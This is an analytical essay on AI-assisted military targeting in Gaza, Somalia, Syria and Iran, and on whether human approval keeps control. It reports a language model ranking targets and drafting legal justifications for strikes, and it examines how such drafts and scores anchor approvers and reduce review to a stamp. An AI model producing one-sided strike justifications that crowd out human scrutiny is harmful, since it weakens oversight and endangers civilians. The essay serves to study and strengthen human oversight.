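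According to +972's sources, about two weeks into the war intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred names nominated by the Lavender program and found 90% of them correct. The military then authorised officers to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the raw intelligence or asking why the program had chosen a name.

The 90% is the share of nominations that were correct, which is the figure an approver needs. If it held for the whole list, the program wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. With a sample of 400, sampling error means the true number could easily be anywhere from 2,600 to 4,800.

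The real error rate may have been higher, because the staff reportedly checked whether people were affiliated with Hamas, which also ran Gaza's government. Someone who had worked with Lavender's developers said that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers, so the program could learn to treat their communication patterns as signs of a militant. A checker who found that a man worked for the ministry might have counted him as correctly identified, even though working there did not make him a member of the armed wing.

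The threshold also changed. A senior officer whom +972 calls B said that on days without enough targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold". At times, he said, a broader definition of a Hamas operative picked out civil defence staff and police officers. An error rate measured at one threshold does not apply to the names that a lower threshold adds. Those names are usually less likely to be correct, and in the earlier invented example only 12% of them were.

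### Twenty seconds for each name

B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, did dozens every day, and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". For alleged junior militants, officers had to check only that the target was a man, because the armed wings have no women. They could do this by listening to the target's voice.

The length of the list helps to explain why the check was so short. At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. At an hour a name, ten officers working eight hours a day would need more than 15 months. A force with such a list can hire many more analysts, shorten the list or shorten the check. The officers describe shortening the check.

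Listening to a voice could expose some mistakes, such as a woman using a militant's old phone, but not whether a man had been wrongly identified as a militant. B. said that a common error occurred when a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or a stranger. Other officers mentioned men who shared a militant's name and nickname, and relatives or police officers whose communications resembled a militant's. An approver who had only a name and a voice could not have noticed these errors, though one who had read the intelligence behind the nomination might have noticed some of them.

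After this check, the military estimated how many civilians the strike would kill. Two officers said that in the first weeks of the war it permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior operative Lavender marked, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander. They said it had previously allowed no civilian deaths when it killed low-ranking militants. These figures resemble the casualty cut-offs that Dorsey fears will replace a judgement about each strike.

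A separate tool called "Where's Daddy?" tracked the marked men and alerted officers when they entered their family homes. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function, but not how it works. The organization also warns that phone locations are not accurate enough to show that a particular person is in a particular place. +972 reports that bombs sometimes hit a house when the intended target was not inside, because officers had not verified his presence in real time. Such a strike could kill only the man's family even if Lavender had rated him correctly.

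By these accounts, the military's most important approval came about two weeks into the war, when it authorised officers to adopt the lists. This was a standing approval to target anyone who scored above the threshold, and the officer's 20-second check added one further condition. Individual officers approved each strike, but they had almost none of the information they needed to refuse one for a good reason.

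B. defended the arrangement, saying that everyone in his unit had lost people on 7 October and that he trusted statistics more than he trusted a newly bereaved soldier. His argument is serious, since an angry analyst may well mistake civilians for militants, but it compares the software with the worst kind of human judgement. The military could also have had a calmer officer check the software's nominations against the intelligence, as its own rules reportedly required, and attacked fewer people.

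Another officer thought junior militants were not worth spending time on and was willing to accept the software's margin of error. This attitude suggests that the problem was the level of confidence commanders accepted. They knowingly accepted one wrong name in ten, lowered the threshold when names ran out, and decided how many bystanders might die with each target. A more accurate program would have put fewer civilians on the list at any given threshold, but commanders could have used up that gain by lowering the threshold again. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, similarly concludes that the evidence suggests the Israeli military used AI more for speed than for accuracy.

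### What the Israeli military denies

Israel's military, the IDF, told the Guardian that none of its AI systems "identifies terrorist operatives" or tries to "predict" who is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources", not a list of confirmed operatives it may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. It also said its procedures require an individual assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for every target, which contradicts the officers' account of fixed allowances.

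The IDF's claim that no such predictive system exists is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 officer's lecture. According to +972, he described a machine that rates people by their resemblance to known militants, then told his audience, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." Such a program predicts whether someone is a militant in any ordinary sense of the word. The IDF may be using "identifies" and "predict" more narrowly, or the tool in the lecture may not be the database in its statement. The officer also stressed that people "of flesh and blood" make the decisions.

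The two sides' accounts of human review conflict less directly than they seem to, because the IDF describes what its directives require and the officers describe what they did. An army can have a rule that analysts must examine every target while commanders tell analysts that checking the voice is enough for junior targets. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), which tries to reconcile the accounts, notes that the IDF does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale.

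Most of what is known about how officers reviewed names comes from the six interviews. +972 did not name its sources, and Fortune (2024) could not verify their claims. Human Rights Watch could not document when and where the military used these tools, or how far it combined them with other intelligence. But the six officers had first-hand knowledge, and one admitted to personally authorising the bombing of hundreds of homes, which seems an unlikely thing to invent. The military could settle much of the dispute by releasing the records of how long analysts kept each file open and how many nominations they refused.

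### The Gospel and the buildings it proposed

Reports often mention Lavender together with the Gospel, a program that proposes buildings and other objects as targets rather than people. An analyst receives its recommendations and decides whether to pass them on. Human Rights Watch, drawing on media reports, says the Gospel's target categories include tunnels and other military targets, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into pressuring Hamas.

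Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until early 2023, said that the division using the Gospel produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of May 2021, compared with about 50 a year in Gaza before. Israeli forces attacked about half of the May 2021 targets. Officers may have reviewed and rejected the rest, or the military may have lacked the aircraft or time to attack them. Nobody has published an account of reviewing the Gospel's nominations comparable to B.'s account of 20-second reviews, so analysts may not have treated buildings as they reportedly treated names.

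After the 2021 fighting, the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank in Washington, found that the military had kept records of what analysts accepted as targets but had discarded the intelligence they examined and rejected. The military could have used the rejected intelligence to train the program to recognize what is not a target. Without it, the military lost much of the benefit of having people check the program. A vice president of the institute hoped that the military had since corrected this.

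Better data would not resolve the objection to power targets. A program may correctly recognise a residential tower, but people have decided that such towers belong on the list, and the lawfulness of attacking one depends on that decision. An analyst who confirms that the building on the screen is the one in the file has not addressed the harder question of whether it should be a target.

Software also helped to estimate how many civilians were near a target. Human Rights Watch describes a tool that divided Gaza into 620 blocks and used phone signals to show how many residents had left each one. Israeli officers told journalists that it helped them decide what they could do in an area and which weapons to use. But Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, and residents whose phones had died could be counted as having left. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data that the Israeli military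 had apparently put online by mistake, with population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. It could not confirm how the military used this data. If the estimates of civilian harm did draw on it, an approver who accepted both the target score and the civilian estimate would have relied on two uncertain numbers.

### Project Maven in Somalia

The US military started using AI to find targets several years before the Gaza war. Under Project Maven, contractors trained computer-vision software on drone footage and other imagery to detect people, vehicles and buildings. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and the data company Palantir took over much of the work. According to the journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, Maven arrived in December 2017 at Baledogle, an airbase in Somalia used by US special forces.

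*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation published in The Intercept with the monitoring group Airwars on 18 November 2026, compares Airwars' records for the two years before Maven's arrival with those for the two years after. The first, second and fourth rows below give the investigation's figures as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026). The third row is derived from the first two.

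| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the rise in deaths corresponds to the rise in the number of strikes. At the earlier average of civilian deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the other 19 correspond to more deaths per strike.

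Maven could have contributed to the two changes in different ways. Software that finds more targets may lead to more strikes even if it labels everything correctly, and Shabibi notes that the increase is consistent with Maven's aims. More deaths per strike could reflect worse identification, but could also reflect larger bombs or strikes closer to villages. The evidence for a change in accuracy is also thin. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. With numbers this small, a gap of that size would occur by chance roughly one time in four if the risk of harming civilians had not changed.

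Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had required near certainty that the target was present and that civilians would not be harmed. The administration loosened this standard and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Contractors also took on more of the work. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the danger of each. Some came before December 2017, so the "before" period includes months under the looser rules and does not reflect the old policy alone.

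Counts of civilian casualties are uncertain. According to The Intercept (2020), US Africa Command maintained in early 2020 that more than a decade of attacks in Somalia had caused two civilian casualties, a woman and a child killed in April 2018. But the command's internal documents listed seven reports from the first half of 2019 alleging that strikes had killed or wounded at least 18 civilians.

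Airwars grades its reports by their sources. Its *US Forces in Somalia* lists at least 91 civilian deaths that US forces have confirmed or that two or more credible sources reported. The deaths in the two periods Shabibi compares total 104, so unless Airwars has since revised its grades, some of them must come from weaker or contested reports. A critique on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, objects that some strikes are attributed to the United States based on general references to "international partners", which might mean another country. Weak attribution would distort the comparison only if it affected one period more than the other. That could have happened if journalists paid more attention to Somalia after the strikes increased.

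The investigation therefore cannot show that Maven caused the additional deaths, and Shabibi does not claim that it does. He considers it nearly impossible to establish AI's role across enough cases because the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. He concludes only that no evidence supports the claim that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The data supports this conclusion, but the missing records also prevent anyone from showing that Maven made targeting less accurate. A useful test would compare strikes with and without Maven in the same months and under the same rules, which only the US government could do.

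Even less is known about the people who approved the strikes. The public figures do not show what the officers saw on the screen, how long they looked or how many detections they rejected. Manson's account suggests a reason for concern. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told her that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars, and she writes that the operational risks of mistakes were lower there. She also reports that the first Maven models detected objects with an accuracy below 30%, and sometimes below 10%, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. These figures may not apply to Somalia, where developers had collected thousands of hours of the footage they first trained the models on.

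### A vehicle near Barisha

Maven's role in a single strike is easier to trace in Syria. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the village of Barisha. Most of the surveillance equipment was pointed at the compound. Maven's software detected a vehicle about 300 metres away that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

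A man named Barakat later told NPR, the American public broadcaster, that he and two friends were driving home from work at an olive press. The helicopters killed both friends, and he lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm, then opened a second review after NPR investigated, but never released the results.

A person approved this attack. The software had correctly identified the target as a vehicle, but the detection contained no information about who was inside. The commander had to judge that quickly, during a raid, when any vehicle near the compound would have looked threatening. Without the software, the commander might never have considered this vehicle. An accurate detector can therefore increase the number of such judgements without providing more information to base them on.

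After US attacks in Iraq and Syria in February 2024, Schuyler Moore, chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped to identify the targets. This was the first public acknowledgement of Maven's role in specific strikes. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. These statements do not establish whether the software found the place where he died or whether an officer could have known that he was there.

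### The Maven Smart System in Iran

By the time the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, Maven had grown from a set of object detectors into a platform that combines satellite images, drone video, radar data and intercepted signals on one screen. Palantir built this platform, the Maven Smart System, under a $1.3 billion contract. According to Military Times, it classifies targets, recommends weapons and assembles strike plans. The language model Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted a legal justification for each strike. Anthropic, which makes Claude, was then in dispute with the Pentagon over other uses of the model.

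The drafted justification may influence an approver more than the ranking does. A legal adviser who starts with a finished argument for the strike has to look for what it leaves out, and anchoring makes that harder. A draft would help the adviser more if it also gave the reasons against the strike, such as the age of the satellite image or the distance to the nearest school.

According to Pentagon figures first reported by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad weather or poor visibility, Maven's rate fell below 30%. The Brennan Center's figures for tanks, mentioned earlier, are similar. An analyst who accepted Maven's labels would therefore have done worse than one who ignored them. The figures do not show whether Maven mostly missed objects or mislabeled them. They also do not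 cover the version in use in 2026, or targets such as naval bases, which do not move and are not hidden under netting.

### What 1,000 targets in a day implies

The software produced hundreds of strike coordinates in the first 24 hours of the campaign, and US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in that time, according to Washington Post reporting cited by Military Times. If one person had approved 1,000 targets over those 24 hours without a break, each would have received about 86 seconds. Ten people sharing the work would have had about 14 minutes for each.

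The general formula is

time per target = (number of approvers × 86,400 seconds) ÷ number of targets to decide that day

Neither number on the right is public. The table shows how much the answer depends on them. In the last column, staff had already reviewed 800 of the 1,000 targets before the war and had to decide only 200 from scratch.

| Approvers | 1,000 decisions in the day | 200 decisions in the day |
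|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds | 7 minutes |
| 10 | 14 minutes | 72 minutes |
| 50 | 72 minutes | 6 hours |

The total therefore does not prove hasty review. Deliberate targeting is meant for campaigns against a state's fixed bases, and American planners may have studied many of these sites for years. Several headquarters could have approved strikes at the same time. One approval may also have covered a base with many separate aim points, each of which might count as a target. The software reportedly produced hundreds of coordinates, so some of the 1,000 targets may have come from other sources.

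The table also overstates the time available for each target, because it assumes that people approve targets for 24 hours without sleep. If each person worked a twelve-hour shift, the same ten people would have about seven minutes for each of 1,000 targets. B.'s account of Gaza is stronger evidence because he reported how long he spent on each name, while the figures for Iran were calculated only by dividing a day by the total number of targets.

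Preparing targets in advance creates a risk, because a file approved years ago describes the site as it was then. The duty to verify continues until the attack, but staff who treat old targets as finished spend less time checking the files whose facts are most likely to have changed.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, an American Tomahawk cruise missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. UN and Iranian officials said at least 168 people were killed, including more than 100 children under 12. Futurism's *The Military's AI Fever Is Leading Into Disaster, Critics Say* gives a toll of more than 175 students and staff.

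The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval installation of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, cited by Military Times, found that the building had been inside the Guards' compound until a wall separated it from the rest between 2013 and 2016. By 2026 the school had been there for several years and had its own website and social media accounts. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had created the coordinates using outdated intelligence from the Defense Intelligence Agency that did not show the school.

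If that is right, a confidence score would have helped little. The missile probably hit the building its planners had chosen, and a program that compared the coordinates with the old file would have found a perfect match. Former military officials told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the stale data that went into Maven. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, had no inside knowledge but took a similar view. He thought it was "almost definitely" a strike on given coordinates, and that the main problem was how close the military site was to the school.

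The officials are probably right about where the error began, but Maven may still have contributed to what followed. It may have taken the old record, ranked the site highly and supplied a legal justification that repeated the mistake. The speed of the campaign may also have left nobody time to check again. Or the site may have been on a list for years and reached the strike plan without Maven. Futurism reported in March that it was still unknown whether AI was involved in choosing the school.

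A person could have caught this error without understanding the software. A recent satellite image would have shown a wall between the building and the base, which was a reason to check how the building was now used, and a search for schools in Minab might have answered that. An automatic comparison with public maps, which some targeting experts want, might also have flagged the error. Each of these checks uses a source other than the intelligence file, in which an approver would have found nothing wrong even after an hour of rereading.

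Staff cuts may have made such checks less likely. Military Times, citing Politico, reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the workforce of the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence by about 90%, and Central Command's civilian casualty assessment team from ten people to one. This left fewer people working on civilian harm, but assessing casualties is different from updating coordinates, so the cuts do not explain the strike by themselves.

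On 12 March, more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon whether AI, including Maven, had identified the school as a target, and whether a person had verified it. Senators had sent a similar request days earlier. Later that month they were still waiting for an official explanation. Reported findings from inside the government concern the old data. According to other accounts, staff had missed a note identifying one site as a school, and analysts had questioned old records.

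The lawmakers' second question is more useful, provided the answer includes dates and sources. If nobody had examined the site since the wall went up, each later approval repeated the first without checking it. If an analyst had raised a doubt that never reached the commander, a longer review by the commander would not have helped unless the commander had asked about doubts. If the commander knew of the doubt, they had both a reason and the authority to refuse the strike, but approved it anyway.

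## When sign-off changes the outcome

When members of Congress asked whether a person had verified the school in Minab as a target, they were assuming that such a person could have stopped the strike. Armed forces assume the same when they describe human approval as a safeguard. Their argument runs as follows:

1. An authorised person decides last.
2. That person can refuse.
3. The decision rests on that person's own assessment.
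4. So people keep control of the strike.

Witnesses at a congressional hearing on 16 September 2026 said that human approval may not be enough to keep control of decisions made with AI, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026). The hearing was held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a body of the US House of Representatives. Its notice, *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, mentions growing concern about "the erosion of meaningful human control over life-and-death decisions". The commission also entered the +972 investigation of Lavender into its record. The five witnesses came from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, two policy institutes and a university. The Pentagon, which relies most on the argument that human approval keeps control, had no witness there to defend it.

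### Deciding last

In a recording broadcast in Democracy Now!'s *Speeding Up the “Kill Chain”*, Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads US Central Command, gave the official view during the war with Iran: "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot." Commanders quoted in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* similarly distinguish between AI that supports and AI that controls the kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

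Deciding last gives the officer an advantage, because they can consider both what earlier staff found and what has changed since. For example, someone who chose the target in the morning could not have known about a bus that arrived in the afternoon.

A commander's approval may change little when a system has already filtered out the alternatives. In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, describes a system that shows a commander one "best" target to approve or refuse, without showing the other options. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which people can see the alternatives but give them too little weight. He classes the 2003 Patriot accidents as automation bias because the crews had contrary evidence in front of them. Teaching officers to be sceptical may help them weigh evidence they can see, but it cannot help them choose an option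 they were never shown.

Cooper's statement can therefore be true even if the software largely determines which targets people consider. If the software nominates a water tanker and overlooks the launcher two streets away, an officer who refuses the tanker saves its driver but does not find the launcher. Talbert wants military doctrine to specify when a system must show competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even if this takes longer. The officer who gives final approval would then have more information and options to consider.

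### The power to refuse

An officer can refuse a target without proving that the software is wrong. In *Human-in-the-Loop or Loophole?* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), research analyst Khyati Singh argues that an operator must be able to dismiss any recommendation, even one with high statistical confidence, because of the context or a "gut feeling". A force can write this power into its orders, so that a refusal stops the strike at once.

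Refusing a target can take much more effort than approving it. Talbert gives the example of a screen on which an officer needs five clicks to question a target and one to approve it. He also considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre, because the person who hears it may stop examining the target and only confirm that the software has examined it. Quotas can also discourage refusals. An inspector would learn more about whether officers can really refuse by asking what happened to those who recently did than by reading the orders.

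An officer who refuses targets on a gut feeling improves the list only if she is more likely to refuse a wrong nomination than a correct one, so she needs some way of telling them apart. Even if she is free to refuse any target, refusing one in twenty at random leaves the approved targets no more likely to be correct than the ones she received.

### The officer's own assessment

Most officers rely on instruments they could not build, so an officer who relies on software has not necessarily given up her own assessment. Singh's comprehension test is a reasonable standard. The operator need not understand the code, but must be able to explain what information the system uses, how it reaches a recommendation and where it fails. In one of Singh's examples, the system cannot tell a fighter carrying a weapon from a civilian carrying a shovel. An officer who knows this will look at what the man is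 holding and make her own assessment with the software's help.

Villar, in *Beyond Anthropic's Red Line*, doubts that an officer can make the legal judgement when software gives her a finished target. Villar accepts that a tool which only presents information leaves that judgement to the person. But a system that generates target profiles picks out features it has learned to treat as relevant, finds people who share them, and presents those people as ready to be attacked, without the surrounding facts. That omission matters most for a civilian who takes part in the fighting, because he loses his protection only while he is doing so, and a profile built from a month of phone data cannot establish what he is doing now.

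Villar's objection is right about an officer who sees only the profile, but it goes too far if applied to every system that nominates targets. A screen can also show the video, messages and dates behind the profile, which gives the officer a chance to restore the context if she opens those files and has time to read them.

Tests of the software cannot show whether officers at a particular headquarters change the outcome when they sign off. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that model evaluations reveal little about how people use AI under stress, in a hierarchy and with little time. The evaluations do not adequately measure over-reliance or anchoring, and they miss operators' gradual loss of skill.

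An officer may also assess one question herself while deferring on another. In *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* (War on the Rocks, 2026), Summers notes that British doctrine separates "could we" strike lawfully, which a legal adviser answers, from "should we", which a policy adviser answers. He imagines an enemy commander in a compound close to an important cultural site. The strike would be lawful, but the commander is in contact with a faction quietly exploring a ceasefire and is about to move to an unknown place. Summers argues that no algorithm can settle whether to strike, so a person has to weigh the options and answer for the choice.

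That is a good defence of only part of the human decision. An officer who spends her few minutes on the ceasefire may accept without question that the man in the compound is the commander. If he is somebody else, her careful political judgement was about the wrong man. People keep control only over the questions that somebody has examined, and a signature on the file does not show which questions the officer examined.

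### How much a review adds

It is possible to measure what the officer contributes. Let e be the share of nominations that are wrong, w the share of wrong nominations she refuses, and c the share of correct ones she refuses. She approves e(1 − w) wrong nominations and (1 − e)(1 − c) correct ones, as fractions of the whole list. So

Share wrong after review = e(1 − w) ÷ [e(1 − w) + (1 − e)(1 − c)]

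Suppose the software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. One officer refuses 5 of the wrong nominations and 45 of the correct ones, or 5% of each. Of the 950 she approves, 95 are wrong, so the error rate is still 10%. A second officer refuses 60% of the wrong nominations and 10% of the correct ones. She approves 40 wrong nominations and 810 correct ones, so 4.7% of her approvals are wrong.

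The formula becomes simpler if it compares wrong nominations with correct ones instead of with the total:

Odds of wrong after review = odds before × (1 − w) ÷ (1 − c)

For the second officer, the last part is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or 0.44, so she cuts the odds by more than half. For the first officer it is 1, so the odds do not change. If an officer rejects correct nominations more often than wrong ones, perhaps because the wrong ones look more typical, her review makes the list worse.

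The second officer stops 60 wrong strikes but also turns down 90 correct targets, or 1.5 for every mistake she catches. Some of those 90 may come back for approval after further checks, but a launcher that drives away may not. The ratio rises as the software improves. If only 10 of the 1,000 nominations are wrong and she refuses the same shares as before, she stops 6 wrong strikes and turns down 99 correct targets, or 16.5 for every mistake. A commander might accept that ratio when the targets are junior militants asleep at home, but not when they are launchers preparing to fire.

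These figures depend on what counts as a wrong nomination. If only mistaken identity counts, an officer who spares a correctly identified commander because a family lives upstairs appears to have made an error. A force should count a nomination as wrong if the strike should not go ahead for any reason the officer could have discovered. People will sometimes disagree about whether a strike should go ahead, especially in cases like the one Summers describes, so the measure works best for errors of fact.

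Commanders can also cancel the benefit of a good review by loosening the threshold. If they loosened it until 200 of every 1,000 nominations were wrong, the second officer would approve 80 wrong nominations and 720 correct ones. Then 10% of the strikes would be wrong, the same as with the stricter threshold and no review.

### What an approval rate leaves out

An approval rate combines good and bad decisions into one number, so a very high rate does not prove rubber-stamping, although critics often treat it as proof. In each case below, an officer receives 1,000 nominations and approves 950.

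| Wrong nominations received | What the officer refuses | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 wrong, 45 correct | 10% |
| 100 | 50 wrong, 0 correct | 5.3% |
| 100 | 0 wrong, 50 correct | 10.5% |
| 50 | 50 wrong, 0 correct | 0% |

The officers in the third and last rows both have an approval rate of 95%, although the first does harm and the second is perfect. A low rate isn't evidence of careful review either, since an officer who refused half the list by tossing a coin would leave the share of wrong targets at 10%. If the Israeli military released the number of Lavender nominations its officers refused, it would help outsiders only if they also learned which nominations were refused and how many of those turned out to be wrong.

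An approval rate can still justify a closer look. If a force has found that one nomination in ten is wrong and an officer approves 999 out of 1,000, she has caught at most one of about a hundred mistakes. Drawing that conclusion requires a measured error rate as well as the approval rate.

### Accuracy and responsibility

A very accurate system makes fewer mistakes, but its accuracy does not determine who is responsible for them. If 1% of 1,000 strikes are wrong, ten hit the wrong target, and the people who lived there are owed an explanation. Singh asks who would be responsible if software mistook a hospital for a command centre: the commander who accepted a near-certain recommendation in a hurry, the analyst who could not see the underlying data, or the programmer who wrote the algorithm years before. She warns of "accountability by default", in which the final operator is held fully responsible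 despite lacking the time or information to challenge the machine.

The formula suggests a fairer division of responsibility. Whoever chose the software and set its threshold largely determined e, the share of nominations that were wrong. Whoever decided how many officers would review them, with what sources and for how long, strongly influenced w. The officer controlled only how she used the time and sources she had. She should answer for ignoring a clear sign that the vehicle was a tanker, but if her superiors gave her only a score and twenty seconds, most of the responsibility should be theirs.

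Under this division, whoever decided that one wrong strike in a hundred was acceptable should also have to defend that decision. The system's 99% accuracy may show that it was reasonable to use, but it does not support a commander's claim that nobody is to blame.

### Stopping or redesigning

The weakness of ordinary sign-off has led to two very different proposals. Human Rights Watch (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions until states have rules and guarantees in place. Summers thinks Western armed forces must redesign human oversight because they cannot keep its present form and also work at machine speed. His point does not depend on his figure of 86 seconds per strike in Iran, which assumes a single approver.

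A moratorium would prevent every mistake caused by wrong software nominations. It would also rule out software that makes fewer mistakes than the analysts it replaces, and would need a definition of "basis" that separates nominating a man from sorting drone footage. Summers' redesign keeps the software's benefits but relies on reviews that nobody has shown to work. A force that wants to count sign-off as a safeguard should first show, under conditions like those it operates in, that its officers refuse wrong nominations much more often than correct ones. Until it can, it should plan as though every wrong nomination will become a strike.

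### Arrangements that might make sign-off a judgement

Several arrangements could lead officers to refuse a larger share of wrong nominations. All of them take time, and one extra minute per nomination adds almost 17 hours of work over 1,000 nominations. Talbert's article, first published by War on the Rocks on 15 January 2026, makes three of the best-known proposals: hiding the confidence score at first, having different people find and approve a target, and requiring a one-sentence reason. He supports them with experience and research on anchoring, but reports no test of any of them. He accepts that some may be impractical in small units or when defenders have only seconds to act.

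**Hiding the score.** In Talbert's version, the analyst sees the system's recommendation and records a first judgement before seeing the score. This should stop the 0.94 from acting as an anchor, but the word "launcher" stays on the screen and is an anchor too. The experiment with trainee teachers supports hiding the recommendation as well, which a force could do by showing the officer the video without a label. She would need longer to find the object, and might stick to a wrong first answer. Hiding everything is impossible when the software is mainly used to pick one vehicle out of hours of footage, since the officer knows that it picked this one for a reason.

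The analyst who finds a target should not also approve the strike, because someone who has spent an hour finding a target may be reluctant to give it up. Companies follow the same principle when they bar employees who order goods from approving the payment. Talbert notes that US forces already work this way in most dynamic targeting, where the analyst who finds a target is rarely the commander who authorises the strike. He suggests a short break or a second check instead for smaller units.

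The benefit of a second sign-off depends on whether the analyst and the approver can catch different mistakes. Suppose each refuses 60% of wrong nominations and 10% of correct ones, independently, and either can stop the strike. Together they refuse 84% of the wrong ones and 19% of the correct ones. Of 1,000 nominations with 100 wrong, 16 wrong and 729 correct ones are approved, so 2.1% of the strikes are wrong, compared with 4.7% with the analyst alone. The approver also adds a salary, some delay and 81 more refusals of correct targets. If both people trust the same score and miss the same mistakes, the second check adds nothing. In *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026) warn of this danger, writing that shared models reduce the variety of thinking through which people notice what a model cannot detect.

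Talbert wants the person who authorises a strike to state briefly why the target meets the criteria at that moment, and to pause if she cannot. Writing the reason may expose a gap she would not have noticed while reading. "Launcher, score 0.94" would be a poor reason, because she could write it without looking at the video. A force could require at least one fact that the software did not supply, such as "patrol saw the launch tube at 14:10". Writing a reason takes perhaps half a minute, or about eight hours for 1,000 targets. Talbert expects people under pressure to find workarounds, and warns that judgement can weaken when compliance becomes a ritual. The easiest workaround is to have a language model write the reason, just as one reportedly drafted legal justifications in the war with Iran.

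A minimum review time for each target removes the advantage of approving quickly. The evidence that more time helps is indirect, since it comes from drivers of automated cars and people matching faces. Singh wants realistic time standards for legal review but does not propose a figure. Spending five minutes on each of 1,000 targets would take 83 hours, or a little over eight hours each for ten officers, and a launcher might move in the meantime. An officer can also let the time pass without reviewing the file. Limiting the number of files each officer receives in a shift would probably work better, because the officer could then spend two minutes on an easy case and twenty on a difficult one.

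An officer can refuse more wrong nominations without refusing more correct ones only if she learns something that distinguishes the two. A second source may provide that information. Talbert describes a training exercise in which he played for the enemy side. His team's AI was monitoring a hotel's cameras and missed a man who left by a side exit with his head lowered, wearing a simple disguise. When another sensor suggested that the man had gone, an analyst rewound the video by hand and recognised him by his uneven walk. Without that sensor, nobody would have had a reason to rewind the video. This is a single anecdote, however, and it concerns a target the software missed, not one it nominated wrongly.

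Checking a recommendation independently requires another drone, another analyst or a delay while somebody asks a patrol. Summers suggests that AI could do some of this work as a "live red team", continuously looking for legal, ethical and strategic reasons against each recommendation. That could help an officer who otherwise receives only the case in favour. But if the red team uses the same old file as the targeting system, it may repeat the same mistake, and officers would soon learn to ignore it if it objected to everything.

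**Planted false nominations.** Airport security software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-rays of real luggage, and supervisors see how many each screener finds. A force could put invented targets among the real ones in the same way. This would give officers a reason to stay watchful even when the software is usually right, and it would provide the most direct estimate of w. If officers refused 30 of 50 planted nominations, the estimate would be 60%, though with so few cases the true rate could easily lie anywhere between 46% and 74%. To estimate c, the force would have to include old targets that it has since confirmed as correct, because an officer who refused everything would otherwise get a perfect result.

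Planting fifty invented files among 1,000 real ones adds 5% to the work, and officers who suspect a file is planted may refuse more real targets. A crew could also be ordered to attack an invented target, which must never happen. Realistic exercises avoid that danger, but officers who know they are in an exercise may be more careful than usual. The invented mistakes must also be as hard to spot as real ones. If they are as obvious as a school bus labelled as a tank, the test will overstate how often officers catch real mistakes.

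Investigators can later audit a sample of decisions to find out what each target really was. The 2021 review of a mistaken American strike in Kabul, which Summers cites, reconstructed what the analysts had seen and assumed. He argues that armed forces improve their procedures through such inquiries, and that they can't do so if nobody can trace how a system nominates targets.

An audit needs records that armed forces do not always have. Hehir (2026) reports in *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It* that the US Department of War said it was impossible to determine whether AI had played a part in strikes that reportedly killed civilians in Iraq in 2024. If a force cannot determine whether AI was involved, it cannot find out whether an officer relied on a score. The system would have to store the model version, the score, the sources on the screen, how long the officer had the file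 open, and her decision. It should do this for refusals too, because auditors who examine only strikes cannot learn how many correct targets officers turned down.

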